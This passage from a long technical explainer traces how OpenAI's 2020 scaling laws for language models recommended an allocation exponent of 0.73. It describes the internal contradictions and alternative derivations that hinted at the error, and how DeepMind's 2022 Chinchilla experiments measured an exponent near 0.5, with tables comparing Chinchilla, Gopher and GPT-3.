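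The equations also imply that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. This gives developers some leeway in choosing a size, but it also makes the best size hard to measure. Under the fitted laws, 20 percent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.9 percent, or 0.03 nats at a loss of 3. Random variation between runs was about 0.02 nats. The differences in loss across this nearly fourfold range of sizes were therefore not much larger than the noise, and a small error that affected some sizes more than others could shift the apparent optimum a long way.

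### Why the correction lowers the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73

Without the batch-size correction, the same training curves gave an exponent of 0.88. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, who reproduced the 2020 results, write the two versions of the law as

N = 1.6 × 10^9 × (C / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.88 (uncorrected)

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C_min / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.73 (corrected)

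The divisor converts operations into petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day.

The correction does not change which model reaches a given loss with the least compute, because the factor 1 + B/B_crit depends only on the loss and so reduces every model's compute at that loss in the same proportion. It does change how much compute goes with each best model, especially for small models. By the two formulas, a model with 1 million parameters is the best choice at 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP of actual compute but at only 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP after correction, less than a quarter as much. For a model with 100 million parameters, the reduction is much smaller, from 3.7 × 10^18 to 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

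The larger of these models therefore takes 190 times as much actual compute as the smaller, but 550 times as much corrected compute. The same increase in model size is spread over a wider range of compute, so the line through them is less steep.

The derivation supports this. If the batch is fixed and far above the critical size, B drops out of step 4 and model size accounts for 13.0 of a total of 14.3. The exponent is then 0.91, close to the uncorrected 0.88. When the batch grows with the budget, some of the extra compute must go to processing the additional text.

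Porian and colleagues tested the correction by tuning the batch size and other training settings for each model, while keeping OpenAI's methods of counting compute and warming up the learning rate. They obtained an exponent of 0.717. So despite the weaknesses of the batch-size law, the correction had roughly the same effect as choosing suitable batch sizes before training.

### The rule at Gopher's budget

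DeepMind's Gopher shows how much the rule demanded at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues put its training compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6,670 petaflop-days. In the corrected law this gives

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × 6,670^0.73 ≈ 800 billion parameters

and the number of tokens is then C/(6N) ≈ 120 billion. The rule therefore called for a model nearly three times the size of Gopher, trained on less than half as much text.

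This calculation treats C as C_min, which is right only for a batch far below the critical size. At the critical batch size, a run uses twice the minimum compute, so only half of Gopher's budget would count as C_min. The other rows of the table use that assumption and the uncorrected law.

| Calculation | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected law, C treated as C_min | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
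| Corrected law, critical batch size | 480 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 |
| Uncorrected law | 3.7 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 |
| Gopher as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |

At the critical batch size, the 2020 constants imply batches of about 14 million tokens and only about 14,000 updates. Kaplan and colleagues give two different constants for D, the number of training tokens, at one petaflop-day. The main text gives 4 × 10^10 and an appendix gives 2 × 10^10. Their definition of D as 2C_min/(6N) yields 2.2 × 10^10, which supports the appendix figure.

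Every row based on the 2020 law is a long extrapolation. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for the default length takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and Gopher's budget was nearly 500 times that. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, where two of the laws give contradictory predictions. They warned that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

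### OpenAI's reasons for its choices, and its caveats

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding tables out of N because the results looked more regular without them. Models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when they plotted the loss against all parameters, but the curves merged into one when they left out the tables, except for models with a single layer or extreme proportions. They took this as a sign that the tables could be smaller without harming performance.

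OpenAI's researchers applied the same exclusion to compute. Their total of 6N operations per token omits the network's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. They also warned that leaving out the attention operation could distort the compute laws for models that are narrow compared with the length of text they read.

OpenAI's researchers relied on a test with a 3-million-parameter model to choose the learning-rate schedule. They trained it with many schedules, including cosine curves, straight lines, and faster and slower decays. They concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant" as long as the learning rates added up to enough over the whole run and the schedule included a warm-up and a final decay almost to zero. The remaining differences looked like noise, which for this model was about 0.05 nats from run to run.

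This was reasonable evidence about the final loss of completed runs. The test did not check whether the loss partway through a long run matches the final loss of a shorter run with its own schedule, and the compute laws depended on such intermediate losses. It also covered only one model size, 3 million parameters, in a range spanning a factor of two million.

The peak learning rate varied with model size, because larger models became unstable at rates that smaller ones could tolerate. Most runs followed a rule of thumb:

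learning rate = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N

This formula gives a learning rate of 0.0013 for a model with a million parameters and 0.00035 for one with a billion. The rate reaches zero at about 12 billion parameters, so the formula could not have been used for a model the size of GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that it breaks down above 10 billion parameters and expected that it could be improved.

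The team listed further caveats in an appendix. They had no solid theoretical explanation for any of the laws, so it was hard to know when to trust them. They were not especially confident in the batch-size law far outside the range of losses they had measured. They had tuned learning rates, but thought they might have overlooked some other setting that affects scaling, such as momentum or the size of the initial parameters.

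The OpenAI researchers' last caveat was that they had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped early, even though they advised developers to stop early. Such runs might do better with a higher rate than models trained almost to convergence, which may need a low rate to stay stable.

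## Signs of the error in equations published in 2020

The main text of the OpenAI paper contained a more serious warning than the caveats in its appendix. The section "Contradictions and a Conjecture" shows that two of the paper's laws cannot both hold at very large compute budgets, which readers could check with only arithmetic. With a little more, they could have used the paper's equation for overfitting to derive an allocation rule with an exponent of about 0.57 instead of 0.73.

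### Where the compute law and the data law collide

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law for the lowest loss that a compute budget can buy, with C_min in petaflop-days:

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050

The 2020 law for dataset size sets a lower limit on the loss, because it describes a large model that has learned all it can from its text. Under the allocation rule, the amount of text grows only as C_min^0.26, so the loss can fall no faster than C_min^−0.025, an exponent half the size of the one in the compute law. At some budget, the compute law must therefore give a loss lower than any model could reach with the text that the rule provides.

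The rule also conflicts with the paper's advice on overfitting. To avoid overfitting, the amount of training text has to grow as N^0.74, where N is the model size. Since the best model size grows as C_min^0.73, the text has to grow as C_min^0.54. The figures below follow from the paper's constants, which give 22 billion tokens at one petaflop-day.

| C_min (petaflop-days) | Tokens under the rule | Tokens needed to avoid overfitting | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss by the data law |
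|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 billion | 28 billion | 2.66 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 73 billion | 330 billion | 2.11 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 4 trillion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 billion | 48 trillion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

Even at one petaflop-day, a model trained under the rule gets slightly less text than it needs to avoid overfitting. This shortfall is consistent with the overfitting requirement, which applies to models trained until their test loss stops falling, because training under the rule ends sooner. The conflict between the two predicted losses is more serious. They meet at about 11,000 petaflop-days, and past that point at least one of the laws must be wrong.

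Kaplan and colleagues put the point where the lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. The token figure is loosely rounded, since that compute and model size imply about 300 billion. The location is very sensitive to the constants. If the paper's other value for tokens at one petaflop-day, 40 billion, is used, the lines cross near 100,000 petaflop-days.

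In January 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the crossing, the compute budget at which it expected its own laws to fail, as "many orders of magnitude away". The paper's default run for a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 14 petaflop-days. But GPT-3, which OpenAI presented four months later, took about 3,600, and DeepMind's Gopher took about 6,700. The largest models of the period were therefore close to the budget at which the laws were expected to fail.

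### Entropy, or a limit on learning from one pass

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in the text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language per token. They thought the crossing could be meaningful even if the loss levelled off before reaching it. For example, adding random tokens to every passage would raise all the losses equally, and the lines would still cross at the same compute.

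Two straight lines with different slopes always cross, however, so the crossing alone is poor evidence about entropy. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues studied the same problem using small images, for which they could estimate the irreducible loss. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, their estimate was 2,013 nats per image from the data law and 2,023 from the compute law. After they subtracted these estimates, the remaining losses still crossed. So for images, the laws fail while the model still has something to learn, which makes the entropy interpretation doubtful for language too.

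Henighan and colleagues proposed a different explanation. A small model learns only part of what it could from one pass through a text, so its loss stays well above the data law. Larger models learn more from each token, and their learning curves move closer to the data law. Eventually models learn nearly everything they can in a single pass, their curves merge with the data law, and further progress requires more text. The compute law would then bend to follow the data law.

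OpenAI's researchers were not certain of this, but they concluded from it that the best balance between model size and data "may eventually change", and that overfitting trends such as those in their January paper and in the work of Rosenfeld and colleagues might end up determining it. They thus publicly raised the possibility of a different allocation rule 17 months before DeepMind published one. However, they expected the change at larger budgets and did not suggest that the exponent was wrong for models they could already train.

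### Apparent support from images, video and mathematics

The October paper also made the 2020 law look more secure. Henighan and colleagues trained Transformers on images, video, image-caption pairs, and generated mathematics problems. They found allocation exponents from 0.64 to 0.75, including 0.71 for video and 0.69 for mathematics. They had not expected the exponent to depend so little on the kind of data. Their median estimate was that data should grow as N^0.4, and they considered anything faster than N^(2/3) unlikely.

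This support was weaker than it seemed, because the new experiments used much of the same method as the old ones. Every model had the same 3,000-update warm-up and trained for at least 250,000 updates, and the team again picked the best model for each budget from points along the learning curves. A bias in that method could have produced similar exponents in every medium.

The comparison with language also mixed corrected and uncorrected exponents. The exponent of 0.73 for language came from the January paper and was corrected for batch size. Henighan and colleagues did not make this correction for the other media because it would have required additional experiments. The uncorrected exponent for language is 0.88, which would have stood out from the rest. Lowering the other exponents by the same 0.15 would have put them between 0.49 and 0.60, but nobody knew how large the correction should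 be for images or video. Henighan and colleagues expected it to be small for large models but said that it "may be worth revisiting".

The paper did add the irreducible loss that the January equations lacked. It estimated this loss at about 1 nat per token for video and between 0.1 and 0.3 for mathematics problems. OpenAI could not obtain a meaningful value for language, even with GPT-3's results, so the language laws remained pure power laws. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* (2022), a forum post written two months after the Chinchilla paper, pointed out that DeepMind's formula has a large constant, 1.69 nats, so its predicted loss levels off while OpenAI's keeps falling. OpenAI had expected a trillion-parameter model to reach a loss of 1.7, but the similarity between the two figures is probably a coincidence. DeepMind's figure is a limit that no finite model reaches, and nats-per-token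 figures depend on how a team divides text into tokens.

A single formula for model size and data also cannot produce OpenAI's contradiction. In a sum such as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a finite model always has a higher loss than an infinite one trained on the same text, so the best loss for a given budget never falls below the limit set by the data. The 2020 laws could cross because the team fitted them separately, to different experiments.

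### Readers who expected data to become the constraint

In November 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist explained the October hypothesis in detail. Larger models do better partly because they learn more from each token, but this gain is limited because no model can learn more from a token than the token contains. The January rule was to stop training when the loss was about 10 percent above the model's final level. The reasoning behind this rule no longer applies once a model is efficient enough to get closer than 10 percent in its first pass over the text.

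Nostalgebraist thought that GPT-3 had roughly reached this stage. In the October paper's graph, the learning curve of the full GPT-3 runs close to the data law, while those of smaller models lie well above it. The graph was only approximate, because GPT-3 processed passages of 2,048 tokens, twice as long as those used to fit the data law, and was trained on somewhat different text. Henighan and colleagues allowed for an error of about 2 percent in the loss, which matters when judging whether two nearby curves have met.

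From this, nostalgebraist concluded that developers would soon use less of any extra compute for model size and more for data, which was the right direction. In the same post, nostalgebraist also predicted that text-only models would not improve much beyond GPT-3, because there was not enough text to increase the training set by several factors of ten. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, was less worried about supply. He estimated that the web archive Common Crawl held a little over a trillion tokens and the titles in Google Books about four trillion words, and thought that developers could find at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl held. Chinchilla was later trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so a shortage of text did not limit models of the GPT-3 generation to 300 billion tokens.

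### A different rule from the equation for overfitting

Finnveden wanted to forecast how much compute future models would need, and the contradiction forced him to choose between OpenAI's laws. For budgets past the crossing he used L(N, D), the equation for models short of both parameters and text:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

It contains no compute, but a model that reads each token once needs 6 × N × D operations. Finding the best model for a fixed budget then takes three steps:

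1. Hold N × D constant. If N rises by 1 percent, D must fall by 1 percent.
2. Compare the effects inside the brackets. The model term falls by 0.74 percent, because α_N/α_D is 0.076/0.103, and the data term rises by 1 percent. At the best N these changes cancel, so the data term must be 0.74 times the model term.
3. Keep that proportion as the budget grows. D must then grow as N^0.74, compute grows as N^1.74, and the best model size grows as C^(1/1.74), or C^0.57.

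The general formula for the allocation exponent is α_D/(α_N + α_D). The fit to the joint equation gives 0.575, and the separate laws for model size and dataset size, where α_D is 0.095 instead of 0.103, give 0.556. The outer exponent has no effect, because raising the whole bracket to a power does not move its minimum. Videau and colleagues use the same fact to show that DeepMind's formula for the best allocation still holds under their modified law.

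The 2020 paper therefore contained the equations for two allocation rules. With 100 times more compute, the first rule makes the model 29 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much text, while the second makes it 14 times larger and uses 7 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues published only the first. They came close to the second when they compared C_min^0.54 with C_min^0.26, but they kept the model sizes from their compute law and did not calculate which sizes would minimize loss under L(N, D).

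Finnveden did not present his result as a correction either. He treated 6ND as a lower bound on compute, because a model must read each token at least once to learn from it. He expected the compute law to remain the better guide below about a trillion parameters.

### How far the alternative rule could be trusted

The exponent is close to DeepMind's 0.50, but the model sizes are not close to DeepMind's. The next table applies the equation to two real compute budgets, first with the constants from the joint fit and then with those from the separate laws.

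| Budget | Model as trained | Best split, joint fit | Best split, separate laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 170 billion, 310 billion | 140 billion, 380 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 240 billion, 400 billion | 190 billion, 500 billion |

Someone who did this calculation in the summer of 2020 would have found GPT-3 almost exactly the right size. At the compute budget of DeepMind's Gopher, the equation recommends about two tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on 20. With the joint constants, the equation also predicts a lower loss for Gopher (1.63 nats) than for Chinchilla (1.69 nats), though Chinchilla turned out to be the better model. The alternative rule would have changed how developers scaled up from GPT-3, but it would not have shown that GPT-3 itself was trained on too little text.

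The runs behind the equation help explain this. They often made many passes over the same tokens, so D counts distinct tokens, while 6ND is the compute needed to train on each of them once. The equation therefore underestimates the compute needed to learn from a given amount of text and recommends too few tokens. In Finnveden's own check, GPT-3 used about six times the minimum compute that the equation gives for its loss, and he attributed the gap to the need for more than one pass.

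Kaplan and colleagues warned that meeting the overfitting requirement would not usually be the most efficient use of compute. They had also used the same amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to limit overfitting, for every model and dataset size.

The constants that fix the best size may be less certain than the exponent. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports 900 fits of this equation. In 183 of them, the fitting program left N_c and D_c almost exactly at their starting values and adjusted only the exponents. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that, because of the equation's form, researchers cannot fit the exponents for model size and data independently. The close match with GPT-3 may therefore be luck.

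After the Chinchilla paper appeared, nostalgebraist suggested that the data law was also biased. Runs on small subsets stop early, and the learning-rate schedule suited short runs badly, so small datasets probably looked worse than they were. The data law had seemed to offer a way around the faulty compute law, but it probably shared one of its faults. This bias would make the loss appear to fall too quickly as the data grows, which would make α_D too large. A smaller α_D lowers the allocation exponent. For example, if α_D were 0.076, equal to α_N, the exponent would be exactly 0.50.

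### Reasons to run the experiment again

By the end of 2020, the published equations gave researchers good reason to measure the exponent again, but no one could work out its correct value from them. Two of the laws contradicted each other without showing which was wrong, and Henighan and colleagues listed three candidates: the data law, the compute law and the trend in the best model size. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to leaving out embedding parameters while working with small models, which no one could have discovered from the 2020 equations alone.

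Still, the gap between 0.57 and 0.73 was large enough to measure with runs far smaller than GPT-3.

OpenAI and its readers had little reason to check the compute law with small runs, because they thought it was right for the models already trained and expected it to bend somewhere near or beyond GPT-3. On that view, small runs would confirm the exponent of 0.73, and only a very large model could show the change. Had they suspected that 0.73 was wrong, they could have looked for the error at the small budgets where OpenAI had first measured the exponent.

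## DeepMind's 2022 experiments and the Chinchilla model

In a paper dated 29 March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind returned to small compute budgets, no larger than a few times that of OpenAI's longest runs. They measured the best model size at these budgets and found that it grew as compute raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50. They then trained Chinchilla, at about 190 times their largest experimental budget, to test whether the result held at Gopher's compute budget.

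### More than 400 training runs

The team trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Many of these models shared a design and differed only in how long they trained. The paper lists 50 designs, the smallest with 44 million parameters. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

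The training text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. The collection was large enough that the models kept training on new text, so the team could use the training loss to estimate the loss on unseen text.

Hoffmann and colleagues included the embedding tables in the parameter count N. Their compute count included attention and the final step that scores every token in the vocabulary, and it is within 10 percent of 6ND for the six models they list as examples. The reported model sizes are slightly uncertain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated all 50 from the listed dimensions with a standard formula and got totals that differed from the reported ones by 4 to 15 percent. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

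The learning rate in each run followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. To decide how long the curve should be, the team fixed the length of training and tried curves from 1 to 5 times as long. When the curve was more than 25 percent longer than training, the final loss was noticeably higher, so they matched the curve to the planned length of each run. OpenAI had instead planned its default curve for 131 billion tokens and used the losses measured partway through as the losses of shorter runs.

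### The lowest loss along the training curves

One of DeepMind's estimates used a method close to OpenAI's. For each model size, the team trained four models with learning-rate decay lengths that spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed the loss curves and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The model size in these runs grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

The lowest-loss point at each compute budget came from the last 15 percent of its training run, when the learning rate had nearly finished decaying. OpenAI's data contained no nearly finished runs at small budgets because its default learning-rate schedule lasted 250,000 updates.

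The method is less precise than its 1,500 levels suggest. At any one level, only some model sizes had a run close to finishing, so the best-performing model size depended partly on which runs existed. Fitting a line through all the levels averages out much of this effect.

DeepMind extended the line to much larger models:

| Parameters | Compute needed, relative to Gopher | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
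| 1 billion | 1/4,761 | 20 billion |
| 10 billion | 1/46 | 205 billion |
| 67 billion | 1 | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion |
| 280 billion | 17 | 5.9 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 221 | 21 trillion |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters stays between 20 and 22 throughout, which is where the rule of thumb of 20 comes from. On this estimate, a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on about 12 times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

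### IsoFLOP curves

An IsoFLOP curve shows the final loss of models that differ in size but use the same compute. DeepMind measured these curves at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At the largest budget, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 500 billion tokens, while one with 16 billion parameters can train on only 31 billion tokens. Between these sizes, the loss falls and then rises, and the best model size for the budget is the one with the lowest loss.

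Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, describe the calculation in three steps:

1. For each budget C, train models of several sizes N, giving each one C/(6N) tokens.
2. Fit a parabola to the loss as a function of log N, and take its lowest point as the best size.
3. Plot the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of compute, and fit a straight line. The slope is the allocation exponent.

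The slope was 0.49. This method uses only the loss at the end of each run, after the learning rate has fully decayed, so it has fewer data points than the training-curve method. The team repeated it with four compute budgets on each of two other datasets and got slopes of 0.50 for web text from C4 and 0.53 for code from GitHub.

An IsoFLOP curve is not exactly a parabola, so the fitted minimum is slightly off. Czech and colleagues showed that if the tested model sizes are centred on the best one, this error multiplies the estimated best size by the same factor at every compute budget and leaves the slope unchanged. With DeepMind's fitted constants and model sizes from a sixteenth of the best to 16 times the best, the error is about 4 percent, much smaller than the gap between the 2020 and 2022 laws.

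### A formula fitted to all the runs

Hoffmann and colleagues made their remaining estimate by fitting the three-term formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses from both sets of runs.

They chose the constants that brought the predicted logarithm of the loss closest to the measured one. Their measure of error gave less weight to large misses than the usual squared error does, so that a few odd runs could not dominate the fit. They started the search from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result:

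L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the irreducible loss, followed by the model term and the data term.

The allocation exponent follows from the formula in three steps, which Pearce and Song also work through:

1. With compute fixed, D = C/(6N). The loss then depends on N alone: L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.
2. As N grows, the model term falls and the data term rises. At the best size, a small change in N leaves their sum unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
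3. Put C/(6N) back in place of D and solve for N:

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The allocation exponent is therefore a = β/(α + β). The constants A and B affect the size of the best model at a given budget, but not how fast that size grows with the budget. DeepMind's values give a = 0.46.

In OpenAI's equation for the length of training, the exponent of the training term is ten times that of the model-size term. In DeepMind's formula, the two exponents are nearly equal, and the data term shrinks slightly more slowly than the model term. The two equations lead to opposite conclusions about the value of more text. They also differ in other ways, including OpenAI's lack of an irreducible loss.

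### Recommendations for Gopher's budget

The next table shows the result of each estimate for 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The team repeated each fit on random samples of the data, and the ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the results. The token count for the fitted formula is C/(6N). The bottom row uses the two readings of the 2020 law discussed earlier.

| Method | Exponent a (range) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
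|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 (0.488–0.502) | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 (0.462–0.534) | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 (0.454–0.455) | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 60 |
| 2020 law | 0.73 | 480–800 billion | 120–200 billion | 0.15–0.4 |

The fitted formula gave a best size of only 40 billion parameters, well below DeepMind's other estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to a slight curve in the data, with the best model size seeming to grow more slowly at higher budgets. The formula fitted the runs below about 10^21 FLOP poorly, and the error measure treated them partly as outliers, which gave the larger runs more influence. But in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which also explains the implausibly narrow range.

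Rounding the constants also changes the best size, which is 32 billion parameters with the constants printed in the paper and 40 billion with the more precise ones that Besiroglu and colleagues found in its source files. The losses below use the more precise constants.

| Parameters and tokens | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion, 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
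| Chinchilla: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Best split by the formula: 40 billion, 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

The limited amount of training text adds four times as much to Gopher's loss as the limited number of parameters does. Using Chinchilla's split between parameters and text lowers the predicted loss by 0.046 nats. Shrinking the model further, to 40 billion parameters, would lower it by only another 0.003, so the disagreement among DeepMind's estimates of the best model size made almost no difference to how well the next model would predict text.

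### A test at 10^21 FLOP

The team compared the new law with the 2020 law at 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute budget. The optimal model size at that scale was 2.86 billion parameters by their training-curve estimate and 4.68 billion by their calculation from the 2020 law. They trained one model close to each size, with 2.80 and 4.74 billion parameters. Both models had the same depth-to-width ratio and peak learning rate, and used batches of half a million tokens.

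At equal compute, the smaller model could train on about 60 billion tokens and the larger on about 35 billion. The smaller model ended with a lower loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues described its advantage as clear.

DeepMind's comparison used a mild version of the 2020 law. The corrected formula, which Porian and colleagues quote, gives 7.8 billion parameters if the whole compute budget counts as C_min, OpenAI's measure of compute for a run with very small batches. It gives 4.68 billion if only half the budget counts, as for a run at the critical batch size. DeepMind may have made that adjustment. It is a fair reading of the law, but it brought the competing model sizes closer together.

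DeepMind's fitted formula also predicts only a small gap between the two models, about 0.015 nats, which is less than the 0.02 nats by which repeated runs varied in OpenAI's experiments. The result favoured the new law, but a single pair of models at one budget provides little evidence about the exponent. The two recommendations differ more at larger budgets, which makes the test easier to interpret.

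### Chinchilla against Gopher

All three estimates put the best model size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind gave Chinchilla 70 billion, the top of that range, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, citing the supply of text and the efficiency of its computers. Chinchilla has 80 layers, as Gopher does, but each is half as wide.

The better split of compute between model size and data also meant that Chinchilla needed about nine times as many successive updates as Gopher, because it trained on nearly five times as much text with half the batch size. Chinchilla's batches started at 1.5 million tokens and doubled to 3 million midway through training, while Gopher's went from 3 million to 6 million. Each Chinchilla update took roughly an eighth as much compute as a Gopher update.

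On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent correctly (67.6 in the paper's results section). Gopher had scored 60.0 percent, and professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

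| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | – |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% | – |
| Natural Questions, factual recall | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.0% |

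The gains were large on exams, reading and factual recall, and small or absent on some tests of common sense. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, scored slightly higher than Chinchilla on PIQA but lower on the three other common-sense tests for which the paper gives both models' scores.

Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection that ranges from patents to film subtitles. Hoffmann and colleagues advised caution about this result because Chinchilla was trained on far more text than Gopher, which made that text more likely to include the test passages. They gave more weight to MMLU, BIG-bench and questions about facts, where they thought this overlap was less of a concern.

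### How much a single large comparison can settle

The sweep stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so its recommendation for Gopher's budget was a long extrapolation. A straight line that fits small models can bend at larger scales, as the 2020 laws were bound to do. Chinchilla showed that moving compute from parameters to text still improved performance at a scale where developers were spending large sums. The gain also extended to answering questions, which the sweep had not measured.

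But a comparison at one budget cannot measure an exponent. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the best model has about 5 billion parameters according to the training-curve estimate. The table extrapolates from that size to Gopher's budget, which is 192 times larger, using different exponents.

| Exponent | Best size at Gopher's budget | Closer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 56 billion | Chinchilla |
| 0.50 | 69 billion | Chinchilla |
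| 0.57 | 100 billion | Chinchilla |
| 0.73 | 230 billion | Gopher |

If the IsoFLOP curve is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, Chinchilla should outperform Gopher whenever the best size is below 140 billion parameters, the midpoint between their sizes on that scale. Any exponent below about 0.63 puts the best size under 140 billion. The result is therefore evidence against 0.73, but the sweep is needed to distinguish 0.50 from the 0.57 that readers could have derived from OpenAI's own equations in 2020.

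Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text from Gopher, used AdamW instead of Adam, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. DeepMind tested the optimizer and precision changes together on a model with 680 million parameters and found that they clearly lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher must come from these improvements, but the paper does not separate their share at full scale.

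Differences in compute probably mattered less. The approximation 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, although DeepMind's own counts for Gopher were higher, at 5.76 × 10^23 and, with a more detailed method, 6.3 × 10^23. Even if Chinchilla did use 17 percent more compute, the fitted formula predicts that this would lower the loss by only about 0.005 nats, compared with 0.046 for the whole change.

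DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost, and it had no comparable pairs of models at compute budgets between the small tests and the final run. A lucky run is unlikely to explain Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, because the advantage held across many tasks. On BIG-bench, for instance, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks.

Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens, soon beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks, but with about five times the compute. This was consistent with the 2022 law, under which a model with a large enough compute budget can win even if that budget is badly divided between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) discussed PaLM in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a summary that DeepMind published two weeks after the paper. They predicted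 that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would have been best for PaLM's budget.

### DeepMind's explanation of the disagreement

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why OpenAI had reached a different exponent, the main one being its fixed learning-rate schedule. They argued that OpenAI had underestimated what a model can achieve with less text because it took losses from partway through runs planned for 130 billion tokens. This underestimate, they said, contributed to OpenAI's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

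Their experiment with different decay lengths supports part of this argument by showing that a badly matched schedule raises the loss. As Porian and colleagues point out, it does not show that the mismatch changes the allocation exponent. If the wrong schedule raised every loss by the same amount, the best model size at each budget would stay the same. The mismatch would raise the exponent only if it increasingly favoured larger models as the budget grew. This could happen if decay helps long runs more than short ones, because losses measured without it would then understate the value of extra text.

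The other reason was the small size of OpenAI's models. Hoffmann and colleagues took the points on their training curves with the lowest loss for their compute, divided them into three groups by compute, and found that each group fit a different line. The lines for the groups with more compute suggested that smaller models would be best at very large budgets. An exponent measured on small models would therefore be too high. The team called this curvature slight and left it for future work, adding that their own law might still overestimate the best size of large models.

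DeepMind's experiment differed from OpenAI's in many ways at once, including the schedule, the range of model sizes, the text, the tokenizer and the treatment of embedding tables, so it could not isolate either cause. That would have required repeating OpenAI's experiment and changing one feature at a time. DeepMind's researchers mentioned the embedding tables only in an appendix, where they noted that the tables' contribution is small for large models, although the tables hold more than a third of the parameters in their smallest model.

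The new design could measure the exponent without establishing why the 2020 measurement had failed. The proposed explanation for that failure was a plausible hypothesis, but it was repeated as fact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the 2020 result to extrapolation from early, unfinished training, although Porian and colleagues had found in 2024 that matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent only slightly.

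## Controlled replications that found the causes of the disagreement

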